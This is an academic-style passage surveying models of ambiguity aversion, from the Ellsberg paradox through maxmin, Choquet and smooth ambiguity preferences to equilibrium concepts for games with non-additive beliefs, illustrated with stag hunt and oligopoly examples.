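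No single probability distribution fits both choices. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow, and set the utility of $100 at 1 and of $0 at 0. The bets on red and on black have expected utilities r and b, so choosing red means r > b. The bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow have expected utilities r + y and b + y, so choosing black or yellow means b + y > r + y. Subtracting y gives b > r, which contradicts the first choice. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two prizes and the contradiction arises for anyone who prefers $100 to $0.

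The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two actions have the same consequence in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that consequence is. Red and black both pay nothing on yellow, and the other two bets both pay $100 on yellow. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so a person who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

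Ellsberg offered the three-color urn as a thought experiment, and later experiments confirmed the pattern. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe one in which MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50% and found the most violations at 33%. Ellsberg also gave an example with two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison, in *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, found that attitudes to ambiguity were much weaker with the three-color urn than with the two urns.

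### The dispute over the sure-thing principle

Ellsberg tried his examples on other decision theorists. Some kept to Savage's axioms, some broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa tended to break them and then feel guilty. When Ellsberg last tested Savage, Savage wanted to keep the choices that violated his own principle.

Experts' persistence in a choice does not make it rational, and Raiffa argued that this choice is not. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and takes the bet on red if it lands heads and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails. This package wins with probability 1/2 whatever color is drawn from the urn. So does the package of the two bets that most people reject, black on heads and red or yellow on tails. The packages are therefore equivalent, although a typical person prefers each bet in the first to the corresponding bet in the second.

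The argument assumes that someone who prefers each part must prefer the package. A person who dislikes ambiguity can deny this, because the two rejected bets hedge each other. If the urn has few black balls, the bet on black is poor but the bet on red or yellow is good, and choosing between them by coin toss makes the chance of winning the same whatever the mixture. Raiffa's example shows that such a person has to value hedges, which is not obviously a mistake. Brewer added that the argument applies only if people are free to choose which side to bet on.

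Ellsberg also imagines an advocate of the axioms objecting that a person's best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so extra caution counts them twice. Ellsberg replies that people may know how little evidence supports their best estimate. When the stakes matter, they can reasonably prefer actions whose expected payoffs do not depend much on that estimate. He also points out that such people do not choose dominated actions and, as one of them, he declines to call them irrational.

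Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler have since argued that any particular prior is arbitrary when there are no frequencies or real symmetries to support one. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, summarizes their conclusion that it may be more rational to admit that the evidence does not determine a prior than to adopt one for the sake of consistency. This seems the strongest point on Ellsberg's side, because Savage's axioms make a person's choices consistent but provide no evidence about the urn.

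### Sets of priors and the security strategy

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that someone with too little information to form one prior considers a set of them. Let f be an action, let the states s be whatever the person is uncertain about, and write E_p(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) for the expected utility of f under the distribution p. The maxmin expected utility of f is

V(f) = min E_p(f) over all p in C,

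and the person chooses the action for which V is highest. The free parameter is C, the set of priors.

For the urn, let C contain every distribution that gives red probability 1/3. A bet on red is then worth 1/3, and a bet on black is worth 0 because in the worst case there are no black balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3 and a bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, so the rule reproduces the usual choices. It can do so without contradiction because the worst distribution differs from bet to bet. This C is extreme, since adding yellow to a bet on red does not raise its value. The usual choices also follow from any smaller set in which red has probability 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from below 1/3 to above it.

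C reflects a person's caution as well as what they know. Suppose someone considers every mixture of black and yellow possible, and gives weight 2/3 to the worst expected utility and 1/3 to the best. This person values a bet on black at 2/9. Someone who uses the maxmin rule, but is sure that black and yellow each have a probability of at least 2/9, has the same preferences over all bets on the urn. An observer who sees only a person's choices therefore cannot tell whether that person is cautious with vague information or very cautious with better information.

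Lo treats the other players' actions as the states in a game. Suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with a probability somewhere between 1 − d and 1. The hunter values Stag at its worst-case expected payoff, 4(1 − d), and Hare at 3, and so chooses Stag if d is at most 1/4. The top of the range does not affect the choice, so a hunter whose range is 0.7 to 1 chooses Hare, although the midpoint of 0.85 would justify Stag.

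If C contains every distribution, the hunter knows nothing about the other's choice, and the rule selects a security strategy, the strategy with the best guaranteed expected payoff whatever the others do. The candidates include mixed strategies. A hunter who chooses Stag with probability x expects 3 + x if the other hunts stag and 3 − 3x if the other hunts hare. The guarantee is the smaller of the two, 3 − 3x, which is highest when x is 0, so the security strategy is Hare. In other games randomizing helps. If Rowena wins when her choice of heads or tails matches Colin's, she can't guarantee herself any chance of winning by picking one side, but she can guarantee an even chance by tossing a coin.

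A player is rarely justified in looking only at the guaranteed payoff. Ellsberg wrote that doing so ignores every probability judgment for which there is evidence. In his urn example, each of the four bets may pay nothing, so a person who looks only at the lowest prize is indifferent among them, even though 30 of the balls are known to be red. Neither this rule nor minimizing the largest regret explains the choices people usually make.

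Ellsberg's own rule scores each option by adding ρ times its expected payoff under the person's best estimate of the probabilities to 1 − ρ times its lowest expected payoff under any distribution that still seems reasonable. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of confidence in the estimate. Ellsberg expected ρ to rise as evidence accumulates, though how to revise ambiguous beliefs is a separate problem.

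### Beliefs that do not add up

Schmeidler's other model, also from 1989, keeps a single belief but drops the requirement that it be additive. A capacity ν gives every event a weight between 0 and 1, and never gives an event less weight than any part of it. The impossible event gets 0 and the certain event gets 1. For the urn, a capacity might give red 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, and black or yellow 2/3. The separate weights of black and yellow sum to 1/3, and the person cannot divide the remaining 1/3 of the weight on black or yellow between the two colors.

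Expected utility then needs a new definition, because multiplying payoffs by weights and adding can give absurd results. Suppose each of three colors has weight 1/2. An action that pays 7, 8 or 9 depending on the color would be worth 12, more than a sure payoff of 10. Choquet expected utility avoids this by ranking the consequences. Let the action have utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₙ in the events E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ. Its value is

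V(f) = u₁ · ν(E₁) + Σ uᵢ · [ν(E₁ or … or Eᵢ) − ν(E₁ or … or Eᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. Each consequence gets the weight that its event adds to the events with better consequences, so the weights always sum to 1. If red or yellow has weight 1/2, the urn's four bets are worth 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3 in the order of the table, which again gives the usual choices.

The free parameter ν reflects both how likely events seem and how much the person trusts those judgments. The capacity in the example is convex, meaning that for any two events A and B, ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) is at least ν(A) + ν(B). Choquet expected utility with a convex capacity equals maxmin expected utility over all the distributions that give every event at least its capacity. In the example, these distributions give red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Capacities that are not convex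 allow a person to seek ambiguity, at least in some choices.

A capacity over ten possible actions involves more than a thousand numbers. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant axiomatized a much simpler kind, the neo-additive capacity, which needs only 11. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, apply it to a player's belief about an opponent. The player has an ordinary probability distribution π but does not fully trust it, and values an action at

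V(f) = (1 − d) · E_π(f) + d · [a · (worst payoff) + (1 − a) · (best payoff)].

The degree of ambiguity, d, measures how far the player distrusts π. The share of d that goes to the worst outcome is a, which measures pessimism. Eichberger and colleagues use the remaining share, 1 − a, and call it the degree of optimism. When a = 1, the rule is Ellsberg's compromise for someone who considers every distribution reasonable, with ρ = 1 − d.

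Allowing for optimism is useful because people do not always avoid ambiguity. In an urn with ten balls of each of ten colors, a bet on one color wins with probability 1/10. Ellsberg thought that many people would rather bet on a color in an urn with unknown proportions, where the chance might be much better. Several experiments have found a similar preference for ambiguity when the chance of winning is small.

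In the stag hunt, suppose π says that the other will certainly hunt stag. A totally pessimistic hunter values Stag at 4(1 − d) and chooses it if d is at most 1/4, like the maxmin hunter. In general Stag is worth

4(1 − d) + d · [a · 0 + (1 − a) · 4] = 4(1 − da),

so the hunter chooses Stag if da is at most 1/4. With d = 0.4, a total pessimist values Stag at 2.4 and hunts hare, while a hunter who divides the doubt equally between the best and the worst values it at 3.2 and hunts stag. If a is at most 1/4, the hunter chooses Stag however little he trusts his belief. Complete ignorance combined with total pessimism, where d and a are both 1, makes Stag worth 0 and gives the security strategy, Hare.

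Only the product of d and a matters in this game, so an observer cannot tell great doubt from great pessimism by watching the hunt. Side bets would let the observer tell them apart, because a bet that pays 1 if the other player hunts stag is worth 1 − da to the hunter, and a bet that pays 1 if the other player hunts hare is worth d(1 − a).

A weakness of the rule in games is that the worst outcome counts even if it comes from an action that no sensible opponent would take. Suppose the other hunter could also sabotage the stag hunt, which would leave a stag hunter with −10 and a hare hunter with 3 as before. For a total pessimist with d = 0.1, the value of Stag falls from 3.6 to 2.6, so the hunter switches to Hare, although he still thinks the other will hunt stag.

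### Penalties and second-order beliefs

Maxmin expected utility treats every prior in C as equally relevant and ignores the rest. The variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini replace this sharp boundary with a penalty:

V(f) = min [E_p(f) + c(p)] over all distributions p.

One can picture a hostile Nature that picks the distribution p to hurt the player but incurs a penalty c(p) for it. The penalty function c is the free parameter, and lower penalties mean more aversion to uncertainty. If c is 0 for the priors in C and infinite for all others, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility.

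A common choice, due to Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, starts from a reference distribution q and sets c(p) = λ · R(p, q). Here R is relative entropy, the sum of p(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)], which is 0 when p equals q and grows as they diverge. A small λ makes it cheap for Nature to move away from q, so it describes a player who trusts q little. Minimizing over p gives a formula that is easy to use:

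V(f) = −λ · ln Σ q(s) · exp(−u(f(s))/λ).

Suppose a hunter's reference belief is that the other will hunt stag with probability 0.9, so Stag's expected payoff is 3.6. With λ = 2, Nature's best choice is to lower the probability to about 0.55, incurring a penalty of 0.82. This makes Stag worth 3.01, and the hunter chooses it by a narrow margin. With λ = 1, Stag is worth 2.15 and the hunter chooses Hare.

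Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth ambiguity model (2005) does not look for a worst case. The player has a probability distribution μ over the possible distributions p, and values an action at

V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p(f)).

The second-order prior μ is the player's belief about how likely each distribution p is, and the function φ represents the player's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is linear, the player averages the distributions and maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave, the player dislikes actions whose expected utility varies with p.

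Two hunters can assign the same overall probability to their partners hunting stag and still choose differently. Suppose the first knows that his partner comes from a village where each person hunts stag with probability 0.8. The second assigns probability 0.8 to his partner coming from a village where everyone hunts stag, and 0.2 to one where everyone hunts hare. Let φ be the square root. The first hunter values Stag at √3.2 = 1.79, which is more than √3 = 1.73 for Hare, and hunts stag. The second values Stag at 0.8 × √4 = 1.6 and hunts hare. An expected-utility maximizer would hunt stag in both cases.

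The model is easy to compute with, but μ can be hard to observe. Opening an urn settles a bet on its contents, but it is less clear how to settle a bet on the probability that a particular hunter would have hunted stag on a particular morning.

### When every model may be wrong

The hunter who considers two villages assumes that his partner comes from one of them. Economists now distinguish three kinds of uncertainty by what a person takes for granted. Formenti takes this classification from *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016). Under risk, the person has one fully specified probability distribution. Under ambiguity, the person has a set of distributions and assumes that one of them is correct, but does not know which. Under misspecification, the correct distribution may lie outside the set. A partner from an unknown third village is a case of misspecification.

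Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give a rule for this case. The person starts with a set Q of models that have some substantive justification, and protects against other distributions according to how far they are from Q:

V(f) = min [E_p(f) + min c(p, q) over q in Q] over all distributions p.

The penalty c(p, q) is 0 only when p equals q, so the models in Q have no penalty and all others have a positive one. If the penalty is infinite for every distribution outside Q, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility over Q. Maxmin therefore describes someone who faces misspecification without worrying about it.

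Suppose a hunter's models put the probability that the other hunter hunts stag between 0.8 and 0.9. The maxmin rule values Stag at 3.2, so he hunts stag. If he fears that all the models are wrong and uses the entropy penalty with λ = 2, Stag is worth 2.35 and he hunts hare. With λ = 10, which represents mild fear, Stag is worth 3.06 and he hunts stag.

Hansen and Marinacci warn that allowing for too many ways a model can be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision. In the stag hunt, a hunter who allows for every possible error without penalizing any returns to the security strategy, and his models no longer affect what he does.

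### Why opponents' choices are a natural case of ambiguity

Ellsberg listed the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent among his examples of ambiguous matters. He also imagined an American who has never heard of cricket. This person would probably follow Savage's axioms when betting on the coin toss that decides who bats first, but might not when forced to bet heavily on which team will win.

Probabilities usually come from symmetry, as with a die, or from records, as with an insurer's data on thousands of fires. Both sources are weak when the uncertain event is another person's choice. Two strangers in a stag hunt have neither, and common knowledge of their rationality does not help, since both actions are rationalizable. Eichberger and colleagues similarly argue that parties to peace negotiations have little basis for exact probabilities because no conflict is quite like another.

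Even Ellsberg's urn involves some strategic uncertainty, since the mix of balls is ambiguous partly because another person may have chosen it with a purpose. Ellsberg noted that a subject may wonder whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, and if so, how and why.

The case for doing without a single probability is weaker when the opponent is familiar, because his past choices may support one. Unlike an urn, an opponent has payoffs and beliefs, so a player can ask which actions would make sense for the opponent. The rules above omit this reasoning, since each takes the hunter's set of priors, capacity or second-order prior as given.

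## Equilibrium with non-additive beliefs about opponents

A hunter with a capacity can use Choquet expected utility to choose between Stag and Hare, but nothing so far connects his capacity with the other hunter's payoffs. An equilibrium concept connects them by requiring that each player expect only actions the opponent would want to take. Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, defined such a concept for two players with capacities. Later papers extended it to more players and to optimists, but they differ on what it means to expect an action when weights do not add up to one.

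### Why a mixed strategy has to become a belief

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's mixed strategy is also the other player's belief about what that player will do. A non-additive capacity can represent a belief but not a mixed strategy. In a stag hunt, for example, one hunter can put weight 0.6 on the other choosing Stag and weight 0 on Hare, but the other hunter can't randomize with those weights because the probabilities of the two actions must sum to one.

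In *Equilibrium for Max-Plus Payoff*, Radul (2026) studies players who choose capacities as their strategies. In this model a player's payoff never falls when the weight of an event rises. There is therefore always a trivial equilibrium in which everyone gives weight 1 to every action, though it is hard to say what a person with that strategy would do.

In the approach of Dow and Werlang, each player chooses a single action and the capacities are only beliefs. They keep one property of Nash equilibrium, which is that every action with positive probability is a best response. Let ν₁ be the first player's capacity over the second player's actions, and let R₁(ν₁) be the set of actions with the highest Choquet expected utility for the first player. Define ν₂ and R₂(ν₂) in the same way for the second player. The two capacities form an equilibrium under uncertainty if

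supp ν₁ ⊆ R₂(ν₂) and supp ν₂ ⊆ R₁(ν₁),

where "supp" stands for the support, the set of actions that the player expects. If both capacities are additive, this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Eichberger and Kelsey's *Non-additive beliefs and game theory* (1994), the forerunner of their 2000 article, extended the definition to any number of players. With three or more players, an equilibrium with additive beliefs need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the players' beliefs may not meet Lo's requirements of agreement and independence.

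### An action that no probability supports

Suppose Rowena chooses A, B or C and Colin chooses L or R. The first number in each cell is Rowena's payoff and the second is Colin's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| C | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

If Rowena thinks Colin will choose L with probability p, A is worth 10p to her and B is worth 10(1 − p). At least one of these is 5 or more, so C is not a best response for any p and is not rationalizable. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena chooses A and B with equal probability, Colin does the same with L and R, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

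Now suppose Rowena's capacity gives L and R a weight of 0.3 each. The prize of 10 from A gets weight 0.3 and the payoff of 0 gets the rest, so A is worth 3. B is also worth 3, so Rowena chooses C. Suppose Colin gives weight 0.6 to C and to any pair of actions that includes C, and no weight to A or B. L and R are then worth 2.4 each, so both are best responses for him. Rowena expects only L and R, and Colin expects only C. These are all best responses, so the beliefs form an equilibrium under uncertainty.

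C is also the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. Dow and Werlang (1993), in a draft of their article, showed by example that such cautious play can be an equilibrium outcome even when it is not rationalizable. If Rowena gives L and R equal weights, she chooses C only if she has enough doubt that each weight is below 0.4. The example also assumes that she does not treat randomizing as a hedge, since tossing a coin between A and B would give her an expected 5 whatever Colin did.

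### Which actions does a player expect?

The support of an ordinary probability distribution is the smallest set of actions with probability 1, which is also the smallest set whose complement has probability 0. For a capacity, these two sets can differ. If a hunter gives Stag weight 0.6 and Hare weight 0, the smallest set with weight 1 is {Stag, Hare}, but the smallest set whose complement has weight 0 is {Stag}.

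Dow and Werlang use the second description. They define a support as a set of actions whose complement has weight 0 but would have positive weight if any action from the support were added to it. Marinacci (2000), in *Ambiguous games*, defines the support as the set of all actions that individually have positive weight.

*Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2013) defines the support of a convex capacity as the set of actions that have positive probability under every distribution that gives each event at least its capacity. For an optimistic player, the paper first separates the player's belief from their optimism. With a neo-additive capacity, where a player partly distrusts a distribution π, the support is that of π.

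A hunter's belief about the other hunter shows how the definitions differ.

| Weight on Stag | Weight on Hare | Dow and Werlang | Marinacci | Eichberger and Kelsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| 0 | 0 | Stag, or else Hare | Empty | Empty |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Both | Both | Stag, if the 0.2 is optimism |

The second row describes complete ignorance. Dow and Werlang's definition gives two supports, and a theorist can use whichever consists of best responses. The other two definitions give an empty support, which Eichberger and Kelsey do not allow in equilibrium. They also prove that for convex capacities all three definitions agree whenever Dow and Werlang's support is unique.

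In the third row, the hunter is sure that the other will hunt stag, distrusts this belief to degree 0.4, and divides the doubt equally between the best and worst outcomes. A hunter who fully trusts the belief that the other is 80% likely to hunt stag has the same weights and makes the same choices. Eichberger and Kelsey would say that the first expects only Stag and the second expects both actions. They concede that a person's choices do not generally determine how much of a capacity is belief and how much is attitude, so the support they assign here depends on the theorist's interpretation.

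Marinacci's definition has a different weakness. Suppose an opponent has three actions, and a player gives weight 1/3 to the first, no weight to the second or third separately, and weight 2/3 to the second and third together, as in the most cautious belief about the three-color urn. Marinacci's support and Eichberger and Kelsey's both contain only the first action, so neither of the other two has to be a best response, although the player puts weight 2/3 on the opponent choosing one of them. Dow and Werlang's definition requires at least one of them to be a best response, which seems more sensible.

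The definition of support also determines whether ambiguity changes the equilibria. If the support included every action that could have positive probability, the support of Colin's beliefs would be A, B and C, and the equilibrium in which Rowena chooses C would disappear, because A and B are not best responses for her. Eichberger and Kelsey report that equilibrium concepts based on this broader support differ little from Nash equilibrium. An earlier draft, *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty* (1992), offers two definitions of equilibrium, only one of which allows cautious play that is not rationalizable.

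### Existence, and what fixes the degree of ambiguity

A natural measure of the ambiguity about an event E is 1 − ν(E) − ν(not E), the weight the player gives to neither E nor its complement. It is 0.4 in Rowena's case. Dow and Werlang proved that a two-player game has an equilibrium for any degree of ambiguity.

Eichberger and Kelsey prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of players with simple capacities. A simple capacity is the neo-additive capacity of a total pessimist whose degree of ambiguity is 1 − γ, where γ, the degree of confidence, is above 0 and at most 1. An action is worth γ times its expected payoff plus 1 − γ times its lowest payoff. The proof constructs a new game by adding (1 − γ)/γ times each action's lowest payoff to all of that action's payoffs. The new game is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium. Multiplying the probabilities in that equilibrium by γ gives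 beliefs that form an equilibrium under uncertainty in the original game.

In the stag hunt with γ = 0.8, Stag's payoffs do not change, because its lowest payoff is 0, but Hare's payoff rises from 3 to 3.75. The new game has three Nash equilibria, in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability 1, 0 or 15/16. Multiplying the probabilities of Stag and Hare by γ gives each hunter's beliefs about the other, which are respectively 0.8 on Stag, 0.8 on Hare, and 0.75 on Stag with 0.05 on Hare. If γ is below 3/4, Hare's payoff in the new game exceeds Stag's maximum of 4, and only the hare equilibrium remains.

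The theorist therefore chooses the degree of confidence, and the equilibrium determines how the player distributes weight over opponents' strategies. Eichberger and colleagues take optimism and pessimism as given and derive the distribution π from the game. Marinacci's ambiguous games allow vague beliefs in the description of the game itself, and he proves that equilibria exist in general. None of these theorems explains why a player has a particular degree of confidence.

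Even slight doubt can remove a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a hare is worth 4, the same as a successful stag hunt. Hunting stag together is still a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to Hare gains nothing. But Stag yields less than Hare if the other hunter chooses Hare, so any loss of confidence makes Hare strictly better. Eichberger and Kelsey find that some lack of confidence rules out dominated actions in a broad class of games.

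Optimism makes it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists, because the usual proofs require players' preferences to be convex and an optimist's may not be. Eichberger and Kelsey avoid the problem by studying games in which higher actions by the other players benefit each player and give that player more reason to choose a higher action. Hartmann and Kelsey (2024) remove this restriction in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper.

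Hartmann and Kelsey represent a player's belief by a set of priors. The player gives weight a to the lowest expected payoff over the set and weight 1 − a to the highest. Their main idea is that moving the set without changing its size or shape leaves the ambiguity unchanged. Suppose two urns each have 100 balls. The first has at least 20 white and at least 40 black balls, and the second has at least 10 white and at least 50 black. The probability of drawing white is between 0.2 and 0.6 for the first urn and between 0.1 and 0.5 for the second. The urns are equally ambiguous because each has 40 balls of unknown color.

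In a game, the theorist fixes the size and shape of each player's set of beliefs, and the equilibrium determines its position. Suppose a hunter's range for the probability of Stag has a width of 0.4. If he expects Stag, his range runs from 0.6 to 1, and if he expects Hare, it runs from 0 to 0.4. The results are the same as with a neo-additive doubt of 0.4. A total pessimist hunts hare even if he expects Stag, so only the hare equilibrium is possible. Two hunters with a = 1/2 can also be in the stag equilibrium.

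Hartmann and Kelsey show that the possible positions of a set have the same structure as ordinary mixed strategies, so the standard kind of existence proof still works. Every finite game has an equilibrium for every degree of optimism, provided that each set has a non-empty support. If each set contains a single distribution, the result is Nash's theorem.

Radul proves existence for games with infinitely many actions, such as all the prices in an interval, but uses the max-plus integral instead of the Choquet formula. For each payoff level t, the player adds t to the logarithm of the weight on getting at least t, and the action's value is the highest of these sums. With Rowena's weights of 0.3, A is worth 10 + ln 0.3, or about 8.8, so she chooses A or B rather than C. If all payoffs were ten times smaller, A would be worth 0 and C would be worth 0.4, so she would choose C. Choquet expected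 utility gives the same choice at both scales, so it is easier to interpret when payoffs are utilities without a natural unit.

### Optimism, pessimism and the type of game

A pessimist gives extra weight to the opponents' actions that hurt him most, and an optimist to the ones that help him most. The effect on behaviour depends on whether actions are strategic complements, meaning that a player gains more from raising his own action when the others raise theirs, or strategic substitutes, meaning that he gains less.

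The stag hunt is a game of complements, with Stag as the higher action. Under neo-additive beliefs with doubt d and pessimism a, the stag equilibrium survives if da is at most 1/4. The hare equilibrium survives if d(1 − a) is at most 3/4, since a hunter who expects Hare still puts weight d(1 − a) on the other hunter choosing Stag. With d = 0.9, only the hare equilibrium remains when a is 0.9, and only the stag equilibrium remains when a is 0.05. Eichberger and Kelsey prove that in games of complements where players benefit from one another's higher actions, enough ambiguity leaves only one equilibrium. This equilibrium is no higher than the lowest original equilibrium if the players are pessimistic enough, and no lower than the highest if they are optimistic enough.

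This differs from selection in a global game, which depends only on payoffs. The two methods agree when doubt is complete and a is 1/2, because Stag is then worth 2, as in the global game. Eichberger and colleagues apply the idea to peace negotiations, where optimism or pessimism can determine whether a peace process succeeds.

Cournot's model of oligopoly, in which firms choose quantities, is a game of substitutes. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total output of two firms, production costs nothing, and neither firm can make more than 6 units. In the Nash equilibrium each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. With d = 0.5 and total pessimism, each firm gives half its weight to a rival output of 6. Each then makes 3.6 units, the price rises to 4.8 and each earns 17.28. Totally optimistic firms make 4.8 units each, the price falls to 2.4 and each earns 11.52. Pessimism helps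 the firms and hurts their customers. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some oligopolies produce less than Nash equilibrium predicts even when there is no clear evidence of collusion.

When firms compete by setting prices, their actions are usually complements, and a pessimistic firm worries that its rival will charge a low price. Pessimism therefore lowers prices and optimism raises them. Eichberger and colleagues find that a firm's owner gains by hiring a manager more optimistic than the owner, whether firms compete on quantity or on price. In Cournot's model, an optimistic manager produces more, which leads the rival to produce less. When firms set prices, an optimistic manager charges more, which leads the rival to charge more too. This agreement is surprising because economists usually find opposite results for quantity and price competition.

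*Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006), an earlier draft of the 2013 article, studies games in which a player's higher action benefits the other players. It shows that optimism raises equilibrium actions when they are strategic complements, while pessimism raises them in symmetric equilibria when they are strategic substitutes. Actions in a Nash equilibrium of these games are too low because players ignore the benefits to others, so a change in attitude that raises actions can leave everyone better off.

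Pessimism can raise or lower contributions to a public good, as an example from Hartmann and Kelsey shows. Two players each receive a prize of 10 if their total contributions reach a threshold, and they do not get their contributions back if the total falls short. Suppose ambiguity is almost complete, and let a be a player's degree of pessimism. If the threshold is 6 and each player can give up to 6, giving 6 guarantees 4, while giving nothing is worth 10(1 − a). Players with a above 0.6 therefore give 6, so two such players together give twice the threshold. If the threshold is 8 and the limit is still 6, the only sensible contribution is 2, in the hope that the other player gives 6. This is worth 10(1 − a) − 2, so only the more optimistic players, those with a below 0.8, contribute.

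More players can increase the effect of ambiguity. In another of Hartmann and Kelsey's games, a contributor gets 1 if everyone contributes and −1 otherwise, and a non-contributor gets 0. Suppose a total pessimist is sure only that each other player is at least 80% likely to contribute, independently of the rest. With three others, the worst-case probability that all of them contribute is 0.512, so contributing is worth 0.512 − 0.488 = 0.024 and the pessimist contributes. With four others, the probability is about 0.41, so contributing is worth −0.18 and the pessimist does not contribute.

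### Can the ambiguity parameter fit anything?

Models with non-additive beliefs can explain many outcomes if the theorist is free to choose each player's degree of doubt and attitude toward uncertainty. Boff and Werlang, in *Oligopolistic competition under knightian uncertainty*, show that varying only the firms' aversion to uncertainty produces every outcome in Cournot's model, including monopoly output and zero output. If production is costly and a rival might drive the price to zero, a firm that is completely pessimistic and has no confidence in its beliefs about the rival produces nothing.

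Hartmann and Kelsey show the same problem in their model. Two players each choose a risky, a moderate or a safe action. The risky action pays 2 if both choose it and −4 otherwise, the moderate action pays 1 if both choose it and −1 otherwise, and the safe action always pays 0. Without ambiguity, the pure equilibria are the three combinations in which both players choose the same action. With suitable doubts and attitudes to ambiguity, all nine combinations are equilibria. For example, an extreme optimist can choose the risky action while a more pessimistic player chooses the safe one. Hartmann and Kelsey admit that a theory that can model almost everything is unconvincing. They suggest either requiring all players to have the same attitude, which rules out the mismatched combinations in this example, or assuming total pessimism or neo-additive beliefs.

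These restrictions help, but they are somewhat arbitrary. A better reply is that the direction of the effects does not depend on the exact parameters. Eichberger and Kelsey prove that, for any fixed limits on ambiguity, more pessimism lowers the highest and lowest equilibria in their games of complements. Data could contradict this kind of prediction, because pessimism that explains low output when firms choose quantities also implies low prices when similar firms choose prices. If an economist has to assume pessimism in one market and optimism in the other, the model fits the data but does not explain them.

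Eichberger and Kelsey also regard a player's attitude to ambiguity as a personal characteristic. If so, an experimenter could measure it with bets on draws from an urn and use the result to predict the player's choices in a game. The degree of doubt is harder to carry over from the urn to the game, because it depends on what the player knows about a particular opponent.

### Do the beliefs have to be accurate?

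In the stag equilibrium with γ = 0.8, both hunters always hunt stag, but each gives Stag a weight of only 0.8. In the public goods game with the threshold of 8, two optimists each give 2, hoping the other will give 6, and both lose their money. Players in a Nash equilibrium make no such mistakes because their beliefs match the others' strategies. An equilibrium under uncertainty requires only that the expected actions are best responses.

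Eichberger and Kelsey reply that actions outside the support are unlikely but that the player cannot rule them out. The player may doubt the opponent's rationality or his own understanding of the game. Rothe similarly defends the gap between this kind of equilibrium and Nash equilibrium as a measure of how far players know that the others are rational. Dow and Werlang add that the notion of knowledge implicit in their equilibrium does not make players logically omniscient, so players need not know every consequence of what they know.

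These replies are persuasive for a single encounter, such as a negotiation without precedent, but weaker for hunters who meet every morning. A hunter who has seen the other hunt stag a thousand times has little reason to leave a fifth of his weight unassigned. Even for strangers, the definition requires each player to identify the other's best responses correctly, and it is unclear how a player who knows too little to trust his belief could do this.

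Dominiak and Schipper (2019), in *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, also ask how players could learn one another's beliefs when learning under ambiguity is poorly understood, and they consider the use of supports ad hoc. They instead define a player as believing an event if nothing outside it affects how the player evaluates any action. By this definition, a hunter who gives Stag 0.6 and Hare 0 does not believe that the other will hunt stag, because the possibility of Hare still lowers the value of Stag.

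Dominiak and Schipper replace equilibrium with Choquet rationalizability. Elimination works as in ordinary rationalizability, except that conjectures are capacities and each player must believe, in the sense just given, that the opponents will choose only from the remaining actions. The surviving actions can be found without calculating Choquet integrals, because they are the same ones that survive repeated deletion of dominated actions in a larger game. In that game a player can also face a set of opposing actions, and each action then gives its worst payoff over the set. A coin toss between A and B gives Rowena 5 against L and 5 against R, but 0 against the set containing both, where C gives 4, so C survives. If it is common belief that the players like ambiguity, C is eliminated, because Rowena's weights on L and R then add up to at least 1 and A or B is worth at least 5.

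This approach also fixes a problem with neo-additive beliefs, which give weight even to sabotage that no sensible opponent would commit. If the other hunter would always do better by hunting hare than by sabotaging the stag hunt, the first round deletes sabotage, and a total pessimist with a doubt of 0.1 goes back to hunting stag. However, the approach makes weaker predictions. In the original stag hunt, neither Choquet nor ordinary rationalizability rules out anything, while equilibrium under uncertainty with γ below 3/4 leaves only Hare.

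## Equilibrium with sets of priors, and whether ambiguity shows in play

In the stag equilibrium with a degree of confidence of 0.8, each hunter allows for the other choosing Hare, although the other has no reason to. Lo objects that players in models like this both dislike ambiguity and know less about each other than players in a Nash equilibrium do, so it is hard to tell which difference produces a result. Lo's own concept keeps the players' knowledge close to what Nash equilibrium assumes and changes only their attitude to ambiguity. We can then ask whether someone watching the game would notice that the players dislike ambiguity.

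### Beliefs equilibrium

Each player has a set of priors over the other's actions and applies the maxmin rule to it. The set is closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every average of two of its members. Players may choose mixed strategies. Let B₁ be the first player's set of priors, and let R₁(B₁) contain every mixed strategy with the highest value for the first player. Define B₂ and R₂(B₂) in the same way for the second player. The two sets form a beliefs equilibrium if

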